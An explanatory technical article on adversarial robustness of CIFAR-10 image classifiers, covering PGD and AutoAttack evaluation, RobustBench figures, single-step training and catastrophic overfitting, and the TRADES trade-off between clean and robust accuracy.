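# Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers: how robustness is gained and what it costs in clean accuracy

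## What is a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, and how is its robustness measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The best ones are neural networks, which are rarely wrong on ordinary pictures. But someone who has a network's code and weights can usually make it misclassify a picture by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. A robust classifier is one whose answers mostly stay the same under such changes. Researchers usually produce one by *adversarial training*, which means training the network on images that are altered anew throughout training to make it fail. The method partly works, but networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks do.

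Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a small dataset that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created. It holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 of them are for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Each of the 10,000 test images counts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, and random guessing would score 10%.

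### How large a change counts

Robustness is only meaningful if the attacker is limited, because anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the whole picture. Researchers therefore fix a *perturbation limit*, usually written epsilon (ε), and test what an attacker can do within it. They generally use one of two limits on CIFAR-10.

The more common one caps the change to each colour value separately. This is a limit on the l-infinity norm of the change, usually set at 8/255. Colour values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 equals 8 levels on the original scale of 0 to 255. All 3,072 values can change at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction.

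The other limit caps the total size of the change, measured by the l2 norm, at 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. An attacker could shift a single colour value by about 127 levels, or shift every value by a little over 2. Each limit therefore allows some changes that the other forbids. A change of 8 levels to every value, which the l-infinity limit allows, has an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. In practice, the l2 limit is easier to withstand. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the published results and found a robust accuracy of 53.4% across 98 models at the l-infinity limit and 76.4% across 20 models at the l2 limit.

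Both numbers are conventions. Researchers chose them small enough that the picture's true class should not change, so that a wrong answer is clearly the classifier's error. They do not cover rotations, stickers or changes in lighting. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes robustness to small changes of this kind as necessary but not sufficient.

Once a limit is set, researchers report two scores. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is, strictly, the share that it classifies correctly under every change the limit permits. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure because nobody can try every permitted change to an image's 3,072 numbers. Researchers instead attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly.

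### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs full access to the network, because it relies on the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing on an image given its correct class, and on the *gradient* of the loss, which tells the attacker, for each colour value, whether raising it would push the loss up or down. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the basis of both attack and training. For the l-infinity limit one step is

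xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

where xₖ is the image after k steps, y its correct class, L the loss, ∇L its gradient with respect to the image, and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so every colour value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α. The symbol Π stands for projection: any value that has gone outside the limit comes back to the edge of it.

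With a limit of 8 and a step of 2, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used, a colour value that is 100 in the original image may end anywhere from 92 to 108. PGD usually begins from a random point inside the limit, say 103. If the gradient is positive at each step, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which is outside the limit, so the projection cuts it back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, some of them downwards, and the gradient has to be recomputed after every step because the best direction for one value depends on the current values of the others.

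A robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used to measure it, as the first CIFAR-10 results already showed. The best network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against FGSM, an older attack that takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient, to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and to 45.8% against twenty. All three attacks had the same limit of 8/255.

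The same paper gave a reason to trust PGD. It restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around an image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. It conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. This held up fairly well for the paper's own model, since later and stronger attacks lowered its accuracy by about three more points, but it failed badly for some other models.

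### AutoAttack

One problem with PGD is its fixed step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that the loss tends to level off after a few PGD steps, whatever the step size, so running the attack for longer achieves little, even though it looks more thorough. The other problem is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class.

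PGD can fail when it uses the cross-entropy loss, because the gradient can vanish. A network produces a raw score, or *logit*, for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. If the top four logits are 10, 7, 4 and 2, with the correct class first and the other six far behind, the correct class gets a probability of about 95% and the gradient is informative. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged, so the classifier makes the same decisions on every image and is no more robust. But the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then stays at its starting point, and the network looks robust. This is an example of *gradient masking*, which a defence can cause unintentionally.

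Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model and has become the standard test of robustness.

The first is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which takes up to 100 steps. Its step size starts at twice the perturbation limit, and it checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the image that produced the highest loss.

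Auto-PGD also supplies the second attack, this time with a loss built to resist rescaling. For a wrong class t, this loss is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

where z_y and z_t are the logits of the correct class and the target class, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. In the example above, aiming at the runner-up gives −3/7. After multiplying everything by 100 it gives −300/700, which is the same number, so the attack still has a slope to climb. It runs once for each of the nine wrong classes.

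FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, whereas PGD looks for the most damaging change inside the limit. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes the method. FAB estimates where the boundary between two classes lies by treating it as locally flat, then jumps to a point on it chosen partly to stay near the original image. Once the image has crossed into a wrong class, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back to the original and repeats the process to find a closer crossing. The attack succeeds if the closest crossing lies within the limit. Rescaling the logits does not affect FAB, because it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing a difference of logits by the size of that difference's gradient, so the scale cancels.

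*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients, only the scores that the network outputs. The l-infinity version starts by adding vertical stripes at the full perturbation limit, then repeatedly picks a random square in the image and pushes each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit. It keeps a change only if the change narrows the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The squares shrink as the search goes on. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries per image. Square Attack is usually the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks on CIFAR-10, but it is the only one that gradient masking cannot affect.

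An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because robust accuracy requires the classifier to be correct under every permitted change. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images for which all earlier attacks failed. Combining them can lower the measured robust accuracy even when each attack works properly, because different attacks succeed on different images. For one model in the AutoAttack study, robust accuracy was 31.19% under the best single attack and 29.35% under all four together.

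### Why the figure is an upper bound

A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is, since a better attack might have worked. The AutoAttack figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Computing the exact value is infeasible for networks of useful size. Some methods give a guaranteed lower bound, which can be close to the AutoAttack figure for networks trained with such guarantees in mind. For example, a small five-layer network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a provable lower bound of 32.24%. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and nobody has a bound nearly as tight for the stronger models.

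AutoAttack's estimates are probably not far off for most models, but a stronger attack can find lower robust accuracy. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) built an attack that learns which starting directions work against a given model and gives up early on images it seems unlikely to succeed on. It found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every one of nearly 50 models, with about a tenth of the iterations. Software can also introduce error. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 comparison of 102 attacks, scored each by how close it came to the best attack known. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, so testing with the second version would have made a model look far more robust than it was.

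### RobustBench and its "best known" column

For this reason, it helps to have one group run the same implementation on everybody's models, as RobustBench does. RobustBench is a public leaderboard with a library of downloadable models. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each model and exclude types that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust: those with zero gradients, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation procedure each time they classify an image. The results are repeatable. When Croce and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model with four random seeds, its robust accuracy of 62.82% varied by less than 0.02 percentage points. The test took almost twelve hours on a single graphics processor.

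The leaderboard lists a "best known robust accuracy" next to the AutoAttack figure. This is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation, including attacks designed for that one model, so it is the tighter upper bound on robustness. The two figures usually agree or differ by a few hundredths of a point, but the gap can be large. A model using an activation function known as k-winners-take-all scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, but 7.40% when the evaluators restarted Square Attack 30 times. Because of that case, Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack print a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it has less information and should not do better than attacks that do. When it does, masked gradients are the likely reason. Large gaps also occur in recent, strong entries. MeanSparse,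 a 2024 modification of a trained network, has the highest AutoAttack figure on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 75.28%, but ranks second because its best known figure is 73.10%.

### Three models and two points of reference

Three public models represent the main approaches to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues used plain adversarial training and released their model in 2019 with the Robustness library, a software package. Rice and colleagues added early stopping in 2020, keeping the network from the point in training when it was most robust. Carmon and colleagues trained theirs on extra unlabeled images in 2019. The table compares these models with an ordinary network and the public model of Mądry and colleagues. WRN-d-w stands for WideResNet, a common network design, with d layers and w times the basic width. ResNet-50 is a related design with 50 layers.

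| Model | Architecture | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 (l-infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WRN-28-10 | no | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | no | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet-50 | no | 87.03% | 49.25% |
| Rice and colleagues | WRN-34-20 | no | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | yes | 89.69% | 59.53% |

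The figures come from RobustBench, and for the four robust models the best known figure is the same as the AutoAttack one. They are lower than the figures first published, which were 53.29% for Engstrom's model, about 58% for Rice's and 62.5% for Carmon's. The three models rank in the same order under the stricter test. They also show little sign of masked gradients. In Croce and Hein's tests, Auto-PGD with the loss that is unaffected by rescaling found nearly all the successful attacks by itself. The other three attacks together broke only one more image out of 10,000 for Rice's model, one for Carmon's and seven for Engstrom's.

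The table doesn't support crediting each rise in the last column to the method alone. Rice's network is far wider than Mądry's and has a different design from Engstrom's, so the four-point difference between Rice and Engstrom doesn't measure the effect of early stopping alone. Carmon's model has the same architecture as the ordinary network but was trained on more images than any other model in the table. Even Mądry's and Engstrom's models, which both come from plain adversarial training and have nearly identical clean accuracy, are more than five points apart under attack.

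## How does plain adversarial training work, and what do Engstrom's models show?

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct class and δ for the change to the image. S is the set of changes that the perturbation limit allows, and E is the average over images. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If a trainer could bring the worst-case loss on an image close to zero, no attack within the limit could succeed on it,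 including attacks not yet invented.

Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a neural network. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximisation, so the network learns to resist the changes that PGD finds, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The outer problem also poses a difficulty, because the worst change to an image depends on the weights, and it isn't obvious that a trainer may ignore this when updating them. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies doing so when the loss is smooth. A trainer can find the worst change, hold it fixed, and take the gradient with respect to the weights as if the changed image were ordinary data. The resulting update still reduces the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments,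 in which training this way steadily reduced the loss on attacked images.

### One training step and what it costs

A training step starts with a batch of images, often 128. With the weights frozen, PGD perturbs every image in the batch. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps. The training code then computes the loss on the perturbed images, using the original correct classes, updates the weights once, and discards the perturbed images. By the next epoch (one pass through the training set), the network has changed, and PGD perturbs each original image again from a new random starting point. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running PGD from several starting points within one training step.

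Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the attack. Each PGD step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about the same as an ordinary weight update. With ten attack steps per weight update, adversarial training therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

Timings in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) closely match this count. On one graphics card, an epoch took 104.9 seconds with seven PGD steps, 25.4 seconds with a single attack step, and 13.1 seconds with "free" adversarial training, a method by Shafahi and colleagues that uses the same backward pass to update both the image and the weights. The times are in the ratio 8.0 to 1.9 to 1, close to the eight, two and one passes per batch that the methods require. But free training needs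 many more epochs, so its total time in these tests was no shorter than that of seven-step PGD.

Robust training also needs larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up assigning every image to the same class, although the same networks learned well from unaltered images. A boundary that keeps a whole region around each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves. For CIFAR-10, they made their network ten times wider, which increased the computation needed for every pass.

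### The Engstrom models

Engstrom wrote the *robustness* library with Andrew Ilyas, Hadi Salman, Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras when they were students in Mądry's laboratory (MadryLab). The library came with several trained networks. The sample run in its documentation trains a ResNet-50 at an l2 limit of 0.5 with twenty attack steps per batch, which by the count above takes about twenty times as much computation as ordinary training.

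The released CIFAR-10 networks are all ResNet-50s. Their makers did no tuning and kept the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) that they used for ordinary training. They expected better hyperparameters to add a few points of robust accuracy. The networks are therefore not the best that plain adversarial training can do, but the l2 networks can be compared directly because they differ mainly in the limit used in training. The table gives the networks' accuracy under 100 steps of PGD.

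| l2 limit in the test | Ordinary training | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 95.25% | 92.77% | 90.83% | 81.62% |
| 0.25 | 7.34% | 81.19% | 82.31% | 75.53% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 62.13% | 70.11% | 68.61% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 20.66% | 40.22% | 52.61% |
| 2.0 | 0.00% | 0.46% | 4.97% | 18.05% |

A network is usually most robust at a given limit if it was trained at that limit, but training at too low a limit does more harm than training at too high a one. At a test limit of 0.5, the network trained at 0.5 does best. The network trained at 0.25 has robust accuracy 8 points lower, and the one trained at 1.0 is only 1.5 points lower. At a test limit of 0.25, the network trained at 0.5 even beats the one trained at 0.25 by about a point, although with one network per setting, a difference that small could be chance.

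Training at too large a limit reduces robust accuracy by lowering clean accuracy, because an image that the network gets wrong before any attack can't count as robust. When attacked at 0.5, the network trained at 1.0 keeps 84% of its correct answers, compared with 77% for the network trained at 0.5. The network trained at 1.0 still has lower robust accuracy because it has fewer correct answers to begin with.

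Clean accuracy also falls steeply as the training attacks get larger. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 95.25%. Training at 0.25 lowers that by 2.5 points, training at 0.5 by 4.4, and training at 1.0 by 13.6. The first 2.5-point loss is well worth accepting, since it raises robust accuracy at 0.5 from almost nothing to 62%. Going from 0.5 to 1.0 loses another 9 points of clean accuracy and is only worthwhile for someone who expects attacks well above 0.5.

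For the l-infinity limit, MadryLab released one robust network, trained at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 87.03%, 8.2 points below the ordinary ResNet-50's. Under 100 steps of PGD, its accuracy is 53.29% at 8/255 and 17.62% at 16/255, so it loses about two thirds of its robust accuracy at twice the training limit.

### Why AutoAttack finds a lower figure

The same network has 49.25% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, four points below the PGD result. MadryLab's evaluation was careful by the standards of 2019. Its PGD used a step size of 2.5 times the perturbation limit divided by the number of steps, so the attack could cross the whole permitted range with some distance to spare. Going from 20 steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy only from 53.49% to 53.29%, which MadryLab took as a reason not to try more steps.

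Croce and Hein's results for each attack help explain the missing four points. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy uses the same loss as MadryLab's attack and also takes 100 steps, but it adapts its step size and carries some momentum between steps. It lowers robust accuracy to 51.72%, which accounts for 1.6 points. Auto-PGD with the loss that resists rescaling, aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, lowers it to 49.32%, which accounts for another 2.4. The remaining attacks lower it very little further.

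Most of that second drop seems to come from targeting specific classes rather than from the loss. Croce and Hein also ran an untargeted version with nearly the same loss and five random restarts, but it lowered accuracy only to 52.65%, a weaker result than with cross-entropy. An untargeted attack tends to push an image towards whichever wrong class seems easiest to reach at the start. If the boundary with that class lies just outside the limit, the attack fails, even when the boundary with another class is within reach. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes separately gives the attack a chance to find that other boundary.

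For the l2 network trained at 0.5, the difference is much smaller: 70.11% under MadryLab's PGD and 69.24% under AutoAttack.

### Training with a single attack step

Each attack step adds computation, so the obvious way to speed up training is to use only one. Mądry and colleagues had tried training with FGSM, the single-step attack, and found that it gave no robustness to PGD at the usual limit. In 2020, Wong and colleagues showed that FGSM training could work if each attack started from a random point inside the limit instead of from the original image. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, measured with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts. All five networks are PreAct ResNet-18s, 18-layer relatives of the ResNet-50.

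| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 minutes |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 minutes |

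Wong and colleagues concluded that single-step training with a random start is as effective as training with PGD. This is true compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published, but Wong's seven-step PGD network was 4.6 points more robust than Wong's best single-step one. On RobustBench, Wong's released single-step network has 43.21% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the Mądry model's 44.04%, and its clean accuracy is almost four points lower.

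Wong and colleagues reached 45% PGD accuracy in about six minutes, whereas Mądry's training code took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of that saving came from a smaller network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same changes, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so using a single step made training less than three times as fast.

### Catastrophic overfitting

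The two zeros in the table are cases of *catastrophic overfitting*, a term Wong and colleagues introduced. Training goes normally for a while, and the network becomes moderately robust. Then, within an epoch or two, its accuracy under PGD drops to zero. Its accuracy under the single-step attack stays high and may exceed its clean accuracy, so someone who watches only the training loss won't notice the drop.

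Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, the gradual fall in robust test accuracy late in adversarial training. In robust overfitting, which also happens with multi-step PGD, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images, but the robustness doesn't carry over to new images. In catastrophic overfitting, robustness to the training attack doesn't carry over to PGD, and PGD accuracy falls to zero even on the training images.

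Wong and colleagues suspected that the single-step attack produces too little variety. If a colour value is 100 in the original image and the attack takes one step of 8, the result is nearly always 92 or 108. The network can then learn to resist changes of exactly 8 levels but not smaller ones. Starting from a random value within the permitted range produces smaller changes too. With a step of 10, a value that starts at 95 and moves up ends at 105, while one that starts at 103 reaches 113 and is cut back to 108. A step of 16 removes this benefit because it spans the whole permitted range, so every value ends at an edge wherever it starts. Consistent with this explanation, PGD attacks on a collapsed network tended to settle on changes between zero and the limit, whereas on a healthy network they mostly ended near the limit.

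The first remedies were a random start, a moderate step size and early stopping. After each epoch, the trainer runs five steps of PGD on one training batch and stops training if accuracy has suddenly dropped. Early stopping only partly helped the two failed configurations, which ended with PGD accuracies of 38.86% and 40.38% and clean accuracies of about 71%.

Later researchers tried many other fixes. Some add stronger noise before the attack step, as de Jorge and colleagues did in N-FGSM. Others penalise a network when its gradient points in different directions at nearby points, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did in GradAlign. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, left the attack alone and replaced the training loss with an upper bound on it:

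L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + dᵀ∇L(f(x)) + ¼‖d‖²

where f(x) is the vector of logits, d is the change in the logits under attack, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The bound holds because cross-entropy is convex in the logits and its curvature is never more than ½. You and Lee credit the gains in robustness to a smoother loss. The last term may also help against collapse in particular, since it penalises any large change in the logits, even one that lowers the loss. After a collapse, many single-step adversarial examples have a lower loss than the original images, and the usual training loss treats that as success.

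### What work from 2026 adds

To measure how narrow a collapsed network's robustness is, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attacked one along the single-step direction with changes of different sizes. Its accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, which is much smaller than the 8/255 used in training. This is good evidence for Wong and colleagues' explanation.

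They also found a cheap warning sign. Single-step training already computes the gradient of the loss at the start of the attack step and, with almost no extra work, at the end. When the loss is close to linear over that distance, the two gradients point the same way. In one run they began to diverge at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before PGD accuracy visibly separated from single-step accuracy. SORA, the training method built on this signal, sets the largest attack step for the next batch by

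α* = min(α_max, α₀ / (1 − v))

where v is a running measure of how well the gradients agree, equal to 1 for a perfectly linear loss. With their settings of 0.02 for α₀ and 16/255 for α_max, the step begins to shrink once v falls below about 0.68. Each colour value then draws its own step size at random between zero and α*.

On CIFAR-10, the limit on the step stayed at its maximum after the first few batches, so the adaptive part did little. It mattered far more on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, where removing it cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. N-FGSM, which works on CIFAR-10, scored 1.90% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, compared with 35.54% for SORA. A fix that looks reliable on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on other datasets.

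*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a related account of the cause. It likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes a network react to a planted trigger pattern. On this view, the single-step perturbations serve as the trigger, and a fix works by making the network rely on the informative features of the images again.

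Training doesn't repair the damage because the training loss is nearly the same for a robust network and a collapsed one, so gradient descent has almost no gradient to follow back to robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network every 100 batches during a collapse. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout that period, and tested networks at points on the straight line between the average and the current weights. When the current weights had collapsed, robust accuracy fell along the line by 69–77% of its starting value, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level.

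Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The result is sensitive to this threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. A threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. The reset also doesn't work for the simplest form of single-step training, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan combined the reset with a loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

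The combination averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, about the same as the 50.49% from multi-step PGD training with weight averaging. Plain single-step training scored 37.28%, even with the best checkpoint kept, and the random-start version scored 43.09%, with a standard deviation of more than five points between runs. Pan's method took 1.05 hours per run and PGD training took about two. On this evidence, Pan's method can match the robustness of multi-step training on CIFAR-10 in about half the time, though perhaps not dependably. Two of Pan's four runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it, but four runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 53%. In one collapse that Pan observed, PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, so it would not have triggered the reset.

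## How does TRADES let a trainer choose between clean and robust accuracy?

Plain adversarial training has no setting for the balance between clean and robust accuracy. A trainer can change the perturbation limit, as MadryLab did with its l2 networks, but that also changes which attacks the network learns to resist. TRADES, short for "tradeoff-inspired adversarial defense via surrogate-loss minimization", keeps the limit fixed and adds a number, beta (β), that sets how heavily training weights robustness against clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives the method by splitting robust error into two parts.

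### Splitting robust error

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. An image adds to it if the classifier is already wrong before any attack. An image also adds to it if the classifier is right but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, so that an attacker can push it across. No image can be in both groups, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error

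where boundary error is the share of all images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. This holds exactly for any classifier.

TRADES makes its gains by reducing boundary error. RobustBench figures give a clean error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and 15.1% and 31.8% for the released TRADES network, which has the same WRN-34-10 architecture. The TRADES network thus has 2.2 points more clean error and 11.3 points less boundary error. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of TRADES, because plain adversarial training does about as well when the trainer stops it early.

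Zhang and colleagues used an artificial example to show that low clean error and low robust error can be conflicting goals. Each image is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates along the line in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips has no clean error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, and its clean and robust errors are both 50%. The second classifier is therefore the better choice if only robust error matters, even though it ignores its input. The example depends on the classes being closer together than the attacker can reach, which may not be true of real photographs.

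### From the split to a loss

A trainer can't minimise the two errors directly. Each is a count of images, which doesn't change when the weights move slightly, so it has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced both counts with a smooth *surrogate loss*, φ.

With two classes, a network can output a single score f(x) whose sign gives its answer. If y is +1 or −1 for the correct class, f(x)·y is positive when the answer is right, and φ(f(x)·y) is small when f(x)·y is large and positive. For an image near the boundary, some permitted change gives an x′ whose score has the opposite sign to f(x), or is zero. The product f(x)·f(x′) is then at most zero, where φ is at least 1. Averaging the largest such value over all images therefore gives at least the boundary error. This leads to the bound

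robust error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess clean loss) + E[ max φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

where R* is the lowest clean error that any classifier could reach, the excess clean loss is how far the average of φ(f(x)·y) exceeds its minimum, ψ⁻¹ converts that excess into classification error, and λ is any positive number.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that no tighter bound of this form holds for every dataset. This worst-case result doesn't imply that the bound is tight on CIFAR-10. They checked the bound's tightness on a much easier task, telling handwritten 1s from 3s, where its two sides differed by less than 0.007.

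For ten classes the loss becomes

L = CE(p(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

where p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, CE is cross-entropy, and β is 1/λ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The correct class appears only in the first term. The second compares two outputs of the same network and needs no label, which makes TRADES convenient for training on unlabeled images.

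The bound doesn't guarantee anything about the networks trained in practice, because Zhang and colleagues replaced ψ⁻¹ with β and PGD only approximates the maximum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also argues that the divergence term isn't *calibrated*, meaning that minimising it need not minimise the error it replaces. The alternative proposed there has a sounder derivation, but it was only about as robust as plain adversarial training when the best checkpoint was kept.

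A TRADES training step resembles one in plain adversarial training, except that PGD increases the divergence from the clean prediction instead of the loss on the correct class. PGD can't start at the original image because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there, so the code first adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues then took ten steps of 0.007 within a limit of 0.031.

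### A two-class example

Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. The network outputs (0.9, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.6, 0.4) on the attacked one, so it classifies both correctly.

- The clean loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105.
- The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226.
- With β at 6, the total is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226, or about 1.46.

Plain adversarial training uses only the attacked prediction, and its loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.511.

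Now suppose the network becomes less certain about the clean image and outputs (0.6, 0.4) on both images. The plain loss stays at 0.511. The TRADES loss falls from 1.46 to 0.511 because the divergence disappears, although the network handles the attacked image no better than before. With β at 1, the same change would raise the TRADES loss from 0.33 to 0.51. The change leaves the loss the same when β is about 1.8 and lowers it when β is higher. On clean images that the network only just gets right, a similar drop in confidence can lead to misclassification, which reduces clean accuracy.

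The order of the two predictions matters because the divergence isn't symmetric. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) notes that the TRADES paper puts the attacked prediction first, while its published code puts the clean one first. The example follows the code. In the paper's order, the divergence would be 0.311 and the total about 1.97, so this image would be penalised more heavily at the same β.

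### What each value of beta buys

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.031.

| β | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
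| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first increases in β add more robust accuracy than they lose in clean accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 4.3 points of clean accuracy. From 1 to 3, the gain is 5.0 points and the loss 3.2. From 3 to 5, the gain is 1.0 point and the loss 2.1. Going from 4 to 5 adds 0.39 points of robust accuracy, barely more than the spread of 0.33 that Zhang and colleagues reported at β = 5. For this network, then, raising β beyond 3 or 4 adds almost no robustness. The sweep does not go high enough to show whether robust accuracy eventually falls. It should fall at very large β, because a network can bring the divergence penalty to zero by giving the same probabilities for every image.

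The trade-off is more favorable with a larger network. With a WRN-34-10, raising β from 1 to 6 increased PGD accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%, a gain of two points for each point lost. With the ResNet-18, raising β from 1 to 5 gained little more than one point for each point lost. The trade-off also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues provide their code with the advice to choose β between 1 and 10.

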